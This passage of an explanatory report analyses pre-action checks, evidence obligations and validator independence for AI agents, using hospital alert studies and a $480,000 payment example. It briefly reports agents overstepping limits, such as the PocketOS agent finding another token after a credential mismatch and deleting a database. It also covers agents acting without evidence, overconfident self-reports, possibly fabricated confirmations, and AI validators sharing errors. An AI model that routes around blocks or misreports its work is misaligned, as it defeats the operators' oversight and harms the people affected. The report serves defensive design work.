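Newer evidence from Shanghai shows how much the strength of a check can matter. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied 123,914 prescriptions that software at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital had flagged during 2024. There were three levels:

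- A reminder only informed the doctor, and 0.99% of these prescriptions did not go out.
- A warning required the doctor to revise the prescription or write down a reason for keeping it, and 54.2% did not go out.
- A mandatory rule required a revision, and 96.91% did not go out.

The differences are very large, but the hospital did not assign prescriptions to the levels at random. Each level covered different rules, and doctors may have agreed more readily with the mandatory ones. The study also counted stopped prescriptions rather than injuries.

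The same study shows how much a rule's wording can affect the number of prescriptions flagged. In April 2024 pharmacists revised the dosage rule for children using one nasal spray. The software had been flagging two to four of these prescriptions a month, and in May it flagged 3,022. Tang and colleagues treat the revision as an improvement. But a mistake in a similar revision to a hard-block rule could make the software refuse thousands of sound prescriptions before anyone corrected the rule.

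Soft alerts are also much better than no alerts. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 systematic review, found that alerts improved prescribing in 58 of 69 studies. Alerts about dangerous drug combinations, the kind in Strom's trial, did so in only five of ten. Only about ten studies measured patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit. Most of the 69 studies fell short of the review's quality criteria.

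### When overriding a warning is right

People override most warnings in hospitals. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Many of the warnings were wrong or irrelevant, and expert reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study. The share judged appropriate was at least 63.4% for allergy warnings but ranged from 0% to 95% for warnings about drug combinations.

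These figures help to estimate what would happen if a hospital turned its warnings into hard blocks. Nothing would change for the warnings that doctors already obey, so only the overrides matter. Let a be the share of overrides that are right, H the average harm from a wrong override, and D the average harm from blocking a right one. For every N overrides, hard blocks would prevent harm of (1 − a) × N × H and cause harm of a × N × D. They do more good than harm if

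H / D > a / (1 − a)

Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, provide a realistic value for a. At primary care practices linked to two Harvard hospitals, where staff had already removed many unhelpful warnings, doctors overrode about 60% of 24,849 warnings about drug combinations. The researchers examined 496 overrides by the 62 doctors who overrode most often and judged 68.2% appropriate. With a = 0.682, a wrong override must be at least 2.1 times as harmful as a wrongful block for hard blocks to be worthwhile.

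But many of those overrides were appropriate only if the doctor did something afterwards. Doctors promised to monitor the patient in 121 of the appropriate overrides, but did so in only 35.5% of them. Across all the appropriate overrides, doctors carried out the desired action 63.3% of the time. If an override counts as right only when the doctor also followed through, a drops to 0.43 and the required ratio drops to about 0.8. So the case for a hard block can depend on whether anyone enforces the promises people make when they override a warning.

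A $4 billion limit on a trading basket is an easier case. Hardly any trader on that desk would have a good reason to exceed it, so a is close to zero, and blocking is worthwhile even if a wrongful block is expensive.

This calculation leaves out two opposing effects. One is alert fatigue, in which frequent false warnings lead people to ignore true ones. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review from July 2026, describes it as a shift from deliberate to habitual responses. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review from December 2025, cites a hospital whose software produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and cut the number of alerts by 75%. A few hard blocks could replace many such warnings and leave people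 with more attention for the remaining warnings.

People also work around blocks. Powers and colleagues found a study in which doctors had to record the purpose of chemotherapy before they could finish a note. They recorded it no more often than before, and some said they avoided the form because of the block. In another, doctors seemed to be entering false data to stay below the threshold for a block. False data is worse than an ignored warning in one respect, because it also makes the record wrong. ISMP's *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023), a medication-safety bulletin, recommends including physicians and pharmacists in decisions about hard blocks to reduce workarounds.

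### What transfers to AI agents

The inequality above applies to agents as well as doctors, because it depends only on how much harm each of the two mistakes does and how often each occurs. It supports hard blocks on actions such as deleting a live database, where a wrong action may be catastrophic and a wrongful refusal usually causes a delay. The case for blocking is weaker when the agent is doing something urgent, such as restoring a failed service. The percentages from hospitals do not apply to agents, since none of these studies measured how an AI model responds to a warning.

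Fatigue probably matters less if the agent receives the warning, because software does not tire. An agent could have read all 711 lines of the Citigroup pop-up, but it would still have had to notice that the one line about the whole basket contained no figure, and work out the total from other data. Fatigue also matters again when a person has to approve the agent's commands.

Another weakness of a soft block on an agent is that it leaves the decision with the system that proposed the action. Hospitals try to make overrides more careful by asking for a reason, but Slight and colleagues found that doctors often failed to do what they had promised. An agent can write a plausible reason for every override with almost no effort, so a written reason alone should count for little.

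"Nearly hard" blocks may also be much less effective against agents than against people. Penn Medicine describes the override in Strom's trial as deliberately inconvenient, yet clinicians still reordered the drug within ten minutes after 83 of the 194 alerts. Inconvenience deters a busy doctor, but a program can repeat a request hundreds of times or try another tool. The PocketOS agent responded to a credential mismatch by finding another token. Blocking one route can therefore lead an agent to use another with fewer controls.

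The faster an action happens, the stronger the case for blocking it. Citigroup's trader had 14 minutes to notice the mistake, and the algorithm was selling slowly enough that less than 1% of the orders it received had gone through by then. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a warning that someone had to read and act on would have come too late.

But a blocked agent may leave its task half done, which can be worse than either finishing or never starting. Suppose an agent is moving a car-rental firm's bookings to a new system. It shuts down the old system, and then a check refuses to let it open the new one. Every step so far was acceptable and the refusal may be correct, but customers now can't book a car. If this happens at night, they may have to wait until somebody comes in to deal with the refusal, much as the patients in Strom's trial waited for their drugs.

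Citigroup's hard blocks also applied to individual orders within a larger basket. They blocked the 58 orders that broke a limit and let the other 291 continue, so even an intentional basket would have gone to market without some of its largest holdings. A limit on the whole basket would have stopped everything before the first sale. An operator can do the same for an agent by checking the complete plan before the first step that is hard to undo. Where the later steps can't be known in advance, the operator can keep the old system running until the new one has passed its check.

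## What must be shown before an action may run?

A hard block helps only if it stops bad actions and allows good ones, which depends on the evidence required. The designer of a check must decide what someone has to prove, what kinds of evidence count, and how strong that evidence must be. These decisions are easy to confuse. For example, a finance officer's signature is good evidence that the officer approved a payment but poor evidence that the bank account belongs to the supplier.

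### What someone has to prove

Before the $480,000 payment can run, four claims have to hold:

- The agent has authority to make the payment, and whoever approved it had authority to do so.
- The payment matches what the finance team asked for.
- The facts behind it are correct: the company owes this sum, has not paid it already, and has the supplier's real account number.
- The consequences are acceptable, for example because the company can still pay its staff on Friday.

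In the PocketOS case, Railway's API checked that the token was genuine, which is evidence only about authority. Each claim breaks down into evidence obligations, the specific things someone must show before the action can run.

AI agents often act before they have this evidence. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested ten combinations of AI model and agent software on 656 simulated tasks, such as refunding a duplicate charge. They counted an action as supported only if the agent had already established every required fact about that exact target. For instance, reading the amount of one charge did not establish the amount of another, even if the amounts were the same. In tasks that called for a single action, the agents acted too early in 37% to 67% of the runs in which they tried to act.

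The agents did much better when they only had to judge an action someone else had proposed. On one set of cases, three of the combinations judged at least 95% of the cases correctly but completed at most 52% when they had to investigate and act themselves. Once an agent had all the evidence, it nearly always acted correctly. This is encouraging for mandatory checks, because requiring evidence before an action targets evidence gathering, the step where agents most often fail.

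An agent's lookup tools also limit what it can prove. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, asked agents to cancel "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" when two reservations matched. When the search displayed one reservation and gave a count of two, 23 of 36 older agents acted in more than half of their runs. When it listed both, only six did. The newest Claude and GPT models in the study always looked up the second reservation and never cancelled either one.

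But when the search returned only the first match, with no sign of another, those newest models cancelled it in 93% to 100% of runs. Better reasoning alone could not have prevented this, because an agent whose tools return the same result for one matching record or two will act equally often in both cases unless it first asks the user. A company with two similarly named suppliers therefore needs a search that lists both.

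Zhao and colleagues propose that an agent may act only if each claim behind the action meets one of three conditions: the agent has seen that it is true, the user has settled it, or the agent has disclosed the doubt while the action can still be undone. Disclosure does not help with a payment that a thief can withdraw within the hour. Agents also often fail to disclose doubts when an action is reversible. When the researchers added an undo tool, 11 of the 12 older agents that acted despite a count of two records told the user about the second record in at most half of those runs.

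### EBL-Core's rules for evidence

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, set out a more formal standard called EBL-Core, a specification for releasing one exact action that an AI agent has proposed. The check receives:

- I, a structured record of what the principal asked for;
- x, the exact action, with every relevant detail filled in;
- K, the root policy, whose rules local managers cannot override;
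- P, the operational policy, which contains local rules;
- the evidence, the relevant circumstances (such as the account balance) and the time.

Each policy produces its own list of evidence obligations, Q_K for the root policy and Q_P for the operational policy. An obligation states the claim, which sources and types of evidence are acceptable, how recent the evidence must be, and how to treat conflicting evidence. The check then gives every obligation one of five statuses. For the obligation "the supplier has confirmed the new account", they could arise like this:

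| Status | Example |
|---|---|
| VALID | The supplier confirmed the account yesterday by an accepted method |
| UNKNOWN | A record of a call exists, but the check cannot tell which account it concerned |
| MISSING | Nobody has contacted the supplier |
| EXPIRED | The supplier confirmed the account, but too long ago |
| CONFLICT | Two people at the supplier gave different account numbers |

An action may run only if the result is VALID. The other four results all lead to a refusal, but people can tell from them whether to make a call, repeat it, or find out which employee was right.

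With B standing for all the inputs together, and leaving out the time and circumstances for brevity, the rule is:

ALLOW if and only if WellFormed(B) ∧ Bound(I, x) ∧ Permit_K(x) ∧ Permit_P(x) ∧ [Status(q) = VALID for every q in Q_K ∪ Q_P]

An action may run only if the inputs are complete and readable, the action falls within the request, both policies permit it, and every obligation from either policy is VALID. Otherwise, the answer is DENY.

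In the specification's worked example, a treasury department asks for a transfer of up to 10,000 USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, to a recipient, Alice. The agent proposes to send 7,500. The root policy caps transfers at 10,000 and requires evidence that Alice is on an approved list and that the account holds enough money. The operational policy lowers the cap to 9,000 and also requires approval from a set number of people. All three obligations are VALID, so the answer is ALLOW, but the money moves only after a further step issues and uses a single-use grant.

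The operational policy can add obligations but cannot remove or reinterpret those of the root policy. It can therefore only shrink the set of permitted actions:

Allow(K, P) ⊆ Allow(K, no operational policy)

A manager in a hurry can't switch off the balance check, for example. This doesn't help if the root policy itself is bad.

Evidence is VALID if it meets the stated requirements, but Wu and colleagues are clear that it need not be true. A provider may lie, a sensor may be wrong, and a person may approve something without understanding it. An approved list altered by a fraudster could therefore still be VALID, and could still lead to an "allow" under ERC-8354. EBL-Core also starts from the structured request, so it cannot detect that somebody misunderstood the original instruction.

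A check can approve an action that should not run even when the evidence is true and the policies are sound, because it may not have received every policy that applies. *Beyond Policy Engines* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two required policies, one that permits an action and one that forbids it. If the software loads only the permissive one, ALLOW is the correct answer under that policy, but the action should not run. The paper proposes taking the list of required policies from a trusted source separate from whatever the software loaded. If that source omits a policy, the check still won't detect the omission.

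Their prototype also had a bug, found in a later review, that could let it approve a payment request after a required field was deleted. A second program, written to verify the prototype's answers, had the same bug and gave the same result.

### An approval covers one exact action

An approval covers only the action that the approver examined. EBL-Core and ERC-8354 both enforce this with a fingerprint of the action. If the agent changes the recipient from Alice to Bob, it needs a new approval, even if the same people would have approved Bob. The request may leave room for choice, such as "at most 10,000", but the action must be fully specified.

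Wu and colleagues also prohibit what they call implicit repair. If someone fills in a missing value, obtains new evidence or replaces a policy, the check must start again. Without this rule, an agent could get approval for an incomplete payment and supply the account number afterwards.

For the $480,000 payment, this means the finance officer has to see the account number. Approving "the supplier's invoice" is not enough, because that description fits both the old account and the new one. Likewise, an approval to publish a file must cover its exact contents, since a file with the same name may contain something else an hour later.

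The fingerprint protects only the details that go into it. If the designers leave out the currency, an approval for 480,000 Hong Kong dollars could release 480,000 US dollars. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) describes a certificate that contains the full record of the action, the approval receipts and the data needed to detect tampering, so that another organisation can examine them later.

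### Why a high score should not be enough

A simpler design would add up the evidence and allow any action with a high enough total. Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, argues against this and proposes a "Right-to-Act" protocol, in which every required condition must hold:

ALLOW if and only if C_i(a) = 1 for every condition i

Here a is the action, and C_i(a) is 1 if condition i holds and 0 if it doesn't. A weighted score instead allows the action if

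w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + … + w_mx_m ≥ θ

where each x measures one favourable sign from 0 to 1, each w is its weight, and θ is the threshold. Suppose the company scores its payment on authority, the purchase order, the absence of a duplicate, the supplier's history and confirmation of the new account. Each has a weight of 0.2, and the threshold is 0.75. A payment that does perfectly on the first four scores 0.8 and goes through, although nobody has confirmed the account.

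This can happen whenever the weights of the other signs add up to at least θ. The company could prevent it by raising θ to 1, the total of all the weights, but then every sign must be perfect and the score becomes equivalent to the Right-to-Act rule. Lavi concedes this. The proof is simple, but it is still a useful warning because the fraud in this example is the kind that leaves all the other signs looking good.

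Lavi gives the example of an online platform that wants to suspend an account. Automated flags, similarity to known abuse, high model confidence and past suspicious activity produce a high score. But the platform has not verified the context, and a hijacked device or coordinated false reports could explain the same signs. Under the protocol, the platform would postpone the decision, refer it to a person or ask for more information rather than suspend the account at once.

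However, a check that requires every condition to pass can easily block good actions. If it has eight conditions and each wrongly fails for 1% of good actions, independently of the others, the check stops 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7%, of good actions. Adding more conditions, even sensible ones, can eventually make people want to remove the check.

Lavi also does not explain how to choose the conditions, or when the evidence for one is sufficient. Even for a seemingly yes-or-no condition such as "the context has been verified", someone must decide how much verification is enough. The two approaches can therefore be combined by using a fixed list of conditions that cannot offset one another and setting a numerical standard for how convincing the evidence on each must be.

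### What each kind of evidence can establish

The table ranks six kinds of evidence by how certain they can make the narrow claim they support, starting with the most certain.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof | A particular program produced this result | Whether the program's inputs were true |
| Re-running the computation | The same inputs give the same result | Whether the inputs and the method were right |
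| Fixed rule | The action is within stated limits | Whether an action within the limits is harmful |
| Confirmation through a separate channel | An outside party agrees with a particular fact | Whether that party is mistaken or an impostor |
| Signed human approval | A particular person approved this exact action | Whether the person understood it |
| A model's judgement | The action looks reasonable to the model | Almost everything else |

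The order changes with the claim. The top three kinds of evidence are almost no help in establishing who owns the supplier's new bank account. The best evidence for that is a phone call to the supplier on a number the company had before the details changed, not the number on the new invoice, because whoever changed the account could have changed that number as well.

Fixed rules are fast and predictable. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) presents the Open Agent Passport, a specification in which an agent carries a signed list of what it may do. A sample passport allows payments of up to $5,000 each and $25,000 a day, and the software checks every tool call against these limits before the call runs. Uchibeke acknowledges that this does not protect against actions that are within the agent's authority but have unintended effects. For example, a $4,000 payment to a thief would pass the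 limits on amount.

Human approval is the usual evidence of authority, but people can disagree about what deserves approval. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes and judge 125 actions by coding agents. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. Simulated reviewers are a poor substitute for real ones, but finance officers probably also differ in their tolerance for risk. Approvers therefore need instructions that state what they must look at.

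A model's judgement ranks last mainly because models are bad at detecting their own errors. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents that succeeded at 22% of tasks had predicted a 77% success rate. Asking the model to look for bugs gave the most realistic estimates. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports consistent overconfidence, but found that the scores were still useful for ranking cases. So it can make sense to ask for more evidence when a model reports low confidence, but not to ask for less when it reports high confidence.

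The agent should not be able to write any of the evidence itself. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* describes EvidenceNet, a 2026 design for agents that manage computer networks. Each item of evidence has a fixed source, an exact query, a test for success and a rule about how recent it must be. A separate component runs the query and records the answer, and nothing the agent writes can create or change that record. In the payment example, the company's phone system or the employee who made the call should record the supplier's confirmation, because an agent could report a call that never happened.

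### How strong the evidence must be

Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, given all the evidence so far. Let L be the loss if a wrong action runs, and D the cost of stopping a good one. Running the action has an expected cost of pL, and stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − p)D. Stopping is better if

pL > (1 − p)D

which rearranges to

p > D / (D + L)

Suppose stopping a good payment costs the company $2,000 in staff time and late fees, and a wrong payment loses the full $480,000. The company should stop the payment if the chance that it is wrong is more than 2,000 / 482,000, or about 0.4%. This is the earlier inequality for hospital overrides, applied to one action at a time.

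The idea is old. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule for machine learning, which is to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a nearly identical threshold for AI agents. Their agent should hand a decision to a person if its chance of being right is below 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error). With the same figures, the agent would ask when p is above 0.417% instead of 0.415%. The difference arises because they count the cost of the person's time even when the agent turns out to be wrong.

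#### Asking for more evidence

A payment check can usually ask for more evidence instead of allowing the payment or blocking it for good. Doctors similarly can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once, and *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for choosing among these options.

Suppose a phone call to the supplier costs $50. It misses 10% of wrong payments and wrongly rejects 2% of good ones. With m for the miss rate, f for the false-block rate and c for the cost of the call, the expected cost of calling and acting on the answer is

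c + pmL + (1 − p)fD

Comparing this with the costs of running and blocking the payment gives two thresholds, about 0.02% and about 3.8%. Between them, the company should call. Below the lower one, the call isn't worth making. Above the higher one, the company should block the payment without calling, because even a reassuring call would leave too much risk.

The same figures also show how convincing the evidence must be. Suppose 2% of payments to recently changed accounts are wrong. Evidence is strong enough to release the payment if it is at least

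[p / (1 − p)] × (L / D)

times as likely to appear for a good payment as for a wrong one. That comes to about 4.9. A reassuring call appears for 98% of good payments and 10% of wrong ones, a ratio of 9.8, so it is enough and brings p down to about 0.2%. A model that approves 95% of good payments and 60% of wrong ones has a ratio of only about 1.6. Its approval would not be enough, even though it is usually right about good payments.

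#### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the company cares only about average cost. A small firm that would go bankrupt from a $480,000 loss should use a larger L. The formula also assumes that nobody recovers the money. If the bank could usually get half back, L would be $240,000 and the threshold would double to about 0.8%. L should include harm to other people too, but a disclosed secret or a lost place in a gym class is hard to price.

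D can also change. If reviewers get tired, each action that a check sends them makes the next review worse. Turan simulated a reviewer who was perfectly reliable for the first 25 actions and then steadily less so. Sending 64% of actions to this reviewer let through 42% of the dangerous ones, while sending every action let through 57%. Turan assumed the fatigue curve, and both miss rates are high because the actions were deliberately difficult. Still, the result is a reasonable argument for limiting checks to actions with a large L.

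p is the hardest number to find. To show by counting that fewer than 0.415% of payments are wrong, with 95% confidence, a company would need about 720 similar payments without an error. Few companies make 720 large payments to recently changed accounts, and some errors would take months to discover. Fraudsters also adapt to the check, so last year's error rate may not apply this year.

Asking the agent for its own estimate of p doesn't solve the problem. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found overconfidence in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and situation they examined. One model estimated its average accuracy at 80%, close to the true 78%, but only because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. When the threshold is 0.4%, even a small error is expensive. If an agent puts p at zero and the truth is 1%, the expected cost is $4,800 for running the payment and $1,980 for stopping it.

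Better estimates may be possible. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that training an agent on the real outcomes of its attempts can make its confidence a reliable early sign of success or failure. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) calls the evidence on models' calibration mixed and notes that good calibration alone cannot prevent fabrication about rare facts. Fraudulent changes of bank details are also rare, so for now it seems safer to use the formula to decide which evidence to require for a whole class of payments than to let an agent calculate p for each one.

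### The payment's evidence obligations

The company could require the following evidence for its $480,000 payment. The expiry times are examples, and each company would need to choose its own.

| What someone must show | Evidence | Expires |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may pay suppliers from this account | The agent's current permissions | After 1 minute |
| Someone entitled to commit $480,000 approved this payment | Signed approval of the exact payee, account, amount and invoice | After 24 hours, or if any of those details changes |
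| The finance team asked for it | The team's authenticated request, and an invoice that is due | At the end of that day's payment run |
| The company owes $480,000 | Matching invoice, purchase order and delivery record | After 7 days, or if any of the documents changes |
| The account belongs to the supplier | A call to a number on file before the bank details changed | After 48 hours, or if anyone edits the supplier's record |
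| Nobody has paid the invoice already | A search of completed and pending payments | After 1 minute |
| The company can still meet its payroll | The current balance and the payroll forecast | After 1 minute |
| Someone can try to recall a mistaken payment | A named employee on duty and an open fraud desk at the bank | When either finishes for the day |

The 0.4% threshold applies to the payment as a whole, so the combined risk from all eight obligations must stay within it. If each leaves a 0.1% chance of an undetected fault, the total is about 0.8%, which is too high. The company would gain most by improving the weakest item, probably the account, and little by adding a second search for duplicates.

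In EBL-Core, an approval to act cannot outlast any of the evidence behind it. Some of that evidence is valid for only a minute, so the company would have at most a minute to pay once all eight items are in place. Software can repeat the one-minute checks just before the payment to meet this limit. The company should collect the slow evidence before searching for duplicate payments, because a search run in the morning would miss a payment that a colleague made at lunch.

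EBL-Core also requires the check to start again if a policy, the evidence or the recorded circumstances change before the action runs. In the worked example, those circumstances include the account balance, so any other payment from the same account would force a new evaluation. The officers' signatures could presumably still count, as long as the payment itself stayed the same.

*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more selective system called ATR, which records the conditions that justify an action and rechecks only those that a change affects. Suppose an agent with a £100 limit has proposed an £80 refund. If the limit falls to £90, the refund can go ahead. If the limit falls to £50, or another worker has already refunded the customer, ATR blocks the refund. If the customer's display name changes, ATR updates the name and carries on.

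In 210,000 runs of 15 test cases, ATR always gave the outcome its developers had specified. A simpler rule, which restarted after every change, restarted needlessly in all 84,000 runs where the change was harmless. But the developers wrote ATR's conditions by hand, so the test shows that ATR follows them, but not that anyone will think of the right ones. Lyu and colleagues warn that a missing condition can let a bad action through.

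In the payment example, any recent change to the supplier's phone number should invalidate the confirmation, even if the account number has stayed the same since the call. If a fraudster changed the phone number before the company called to confirm the account, the fraudster answered the call. Such a change could easily look like a harmless update to a contact record.

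## Who may act as validator, and what makes one independent?

Calling a validator "independent" means little until someone specifies what it is independent of. Two validators checking the $480,000 payment can be fooled as easily as one if both call a phone number that a fraudster has changed in the supplier's record. They may work for different firms and use different software, but they rely on the same record.

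Organisational independence depends on who the validator works for. If the finance officer who reviews the payment reports to the manager who wants it paid today, the officer may approve it to avoid an argument.

Financial independence depends on who chooses and pays the validator. An outside firm has its own management, but it still has a reason to approve the agent's actions if the purchasing department can replace it with a more lenient firm.

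A validator is technically independent if it shares no code, models or data with the agent. A second copy of the agent's model will probably misread an ambiguous invoice the same way.

Informational independence depends on whether the validator sees the facts directly or only the agent's summary of them. If the agent reports that the supplier confirmed the new account when nobody called the supplier, even a careful outsider cannot detect the error from the summary alone.

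Many people and programs could act as validator for some part of the payment, but none of them is independent in every respect.

| Validator | Employer | Who chooses and pays it | What it shares with the agent | What it sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own model, asked again | None; the operator runs it | The operator | Almost everything | The agent's account |
| A finance officer who reads the agent's summary | The company | The company | No software | The agent's account |
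| A program that compares the payment with the order and the ledger | None; the company runs it | The company | The company's records | Those records, directly |
| An outside audit firm | Itself | The company | Perhaps the same AI model | Whatever the company sends |
| The company's bank | Itself | The company, through its fees | Nothing | The receiving account, but not the order |
| The supplier, by phone | Itself | Nobody pays it to check | Nothing | Its own account number and invoice |

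The supplier is the best source for its own account number but a poor one for whether the company owes it $480,000. The finance officer's weakness is seeing only the summary, which is much easier to fix because the company can show the officer the records instead.

### Separate authors, shared mistakes

Engineers have long tried to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and comparing the outputs. The usual calculation of the benefits of this method, called N-version programming, assumes that the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption directly.

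Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked separately from the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

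Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on only about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is fine mathematically but can give wrong results when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot about 180 degrees. Using students from two universities didn't help much, because the shared faults in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis all involved programs from both.

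Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem and accepted that N-version programming might still be useful. Some of its supporters still criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately (*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*). In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to reduce shared faults.

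The result also holds for AI-written programs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to coding agents from five product lines, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson had not blamed the specification for the errors in their study. In a payment check, the company's written policy plays the same role as the specification, so two validators that apply the same unclear policy can make the same mistake even if they have nothing else in common.

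Redundancy still reduced failures. Single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs, while groups of three deciding by majority vote failed on 131. More than two-thirds of the possible groups never failed.

### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose two validators each miss 10% of wrong payments, and a payment needs approval from both. If their misses are independent, they both miss 10% × 10%, or 1%, of wrong payments.

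Now suppose 30% of each validator's misses come from a cause that affects both, such as an altered supplier record. Out of 10,000 wrong payments, each validator misses 1,000. Both miss the same 300 because of the shared cause. Each also misses another 700, or 7%, for reasons of its own, so by chance both miss about 7% × 7% of the 10,000, which is 49 payments. In total, about 349 wrong payments, or 3.5%, get past both validators.

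With q for each validator's miss rate and b for the share of its misses that come from the common cause, the joint miss rate is

bq + [(1 − b)q]²

The first term is the shared cause and the second is coincidence. (This treats the two as separate, which is slightly inexact but makes almost no difference at these rates.)

A third validator with the same weakness would reduce the joint miss rate only from 3.5% to 3.03%, because all three would still miss the same 300 payments. If the validators were fully independent, adding a third would reduce the rate from 1% to 0.1%. Reducing b from 30% to 10% would lower the original pair's joint miss rate to 1.8%. Removing a shared cause can therefore be much more useful than adding a validator.

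Expected losses follow a similar pattern. Suppose, as before, that 2% of payments to recently changed accounts are wrong and that each wrong payment loses $480,000. With one validator, the expected loss is $960 per payment. A second validator with the shared weakness reduces it to about $335, so even an imperfectly independent validator saves far more than the $50 cost of a phone call. A third saves only about $44 more, which is less than the call costs.

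The value of b depends on what is wrong with the payment. If the agent has entered $480,000 for an invoice of $48,000, two people who each look at the invoice will probably make few of the same mistakes. But if a fraudster has altered a record that both validators rely on, b is close to 1 and the second validator adds almost no protection. A company that knows only the average value of b could therefore be badly wrong about its value for the kind of fraud it fears most.

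### Do different language models make different mistakes?

A validator model may make the same mistakes as the agent it checks, even if the agent is built on another developer's model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared multiple-choice answers from more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On a second set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so using better models may not solve the problem.

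Shared errors also made the models worse judges. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another's, the judging model tended to overrate models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

To apply such findings to the two payment validators, it helps to have a formula based on correlation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the joint miss rate as

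p_1p_2 + r√[p_1(1 − p_1)p_2(1 − p_2)]

where p_1 and p_2 are the two miss rates and r is the correlation between the errors. If both miss rates are 10%, this comes to 1% + 9% × r. The joint rate of 3.5% in the example therefore corresponds to an r of about 0.28. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge the same factual claims and measured average correlations of 0.25 to 0.28, so a 30% shared cause is a realistic assumption for two AI validators, and perhaps a slightly generous one.

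Other researchers have found more overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is roughly

k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

which for nine judges is about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent judges would have done this less than once. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best single member 71.8%. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings. But when all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong on about 9% of the items.

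Models also share errors on legal questions, where right answers are less a matter of taste. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

People seem to differ from one another more than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average error correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

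Even a measured correlation between pairs of validators' errors can understate the risk that they all fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers the same 330 maths questions. All 67 were wrong on 17 questions (5.2%), although the correlations between pairs implied only about 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, and an error in the answer key would also make every model appear wrong. But Chen found a similar excess of shared failures in coding tasks.

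#### Does a different model family help?

Choosing a model from another family may help only a little. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, it reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the models' judgements, that share rose slightly. The accuracy of the individual models mattered more than whether they came from different families.

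A model may also favour text from its own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models compare pairs of answers to 194 prompts, for a total of 9,312 judgments. Judges gave their own family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges gave the same answers. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, also found that leading models were modestly more lenient towards their own family's answers.

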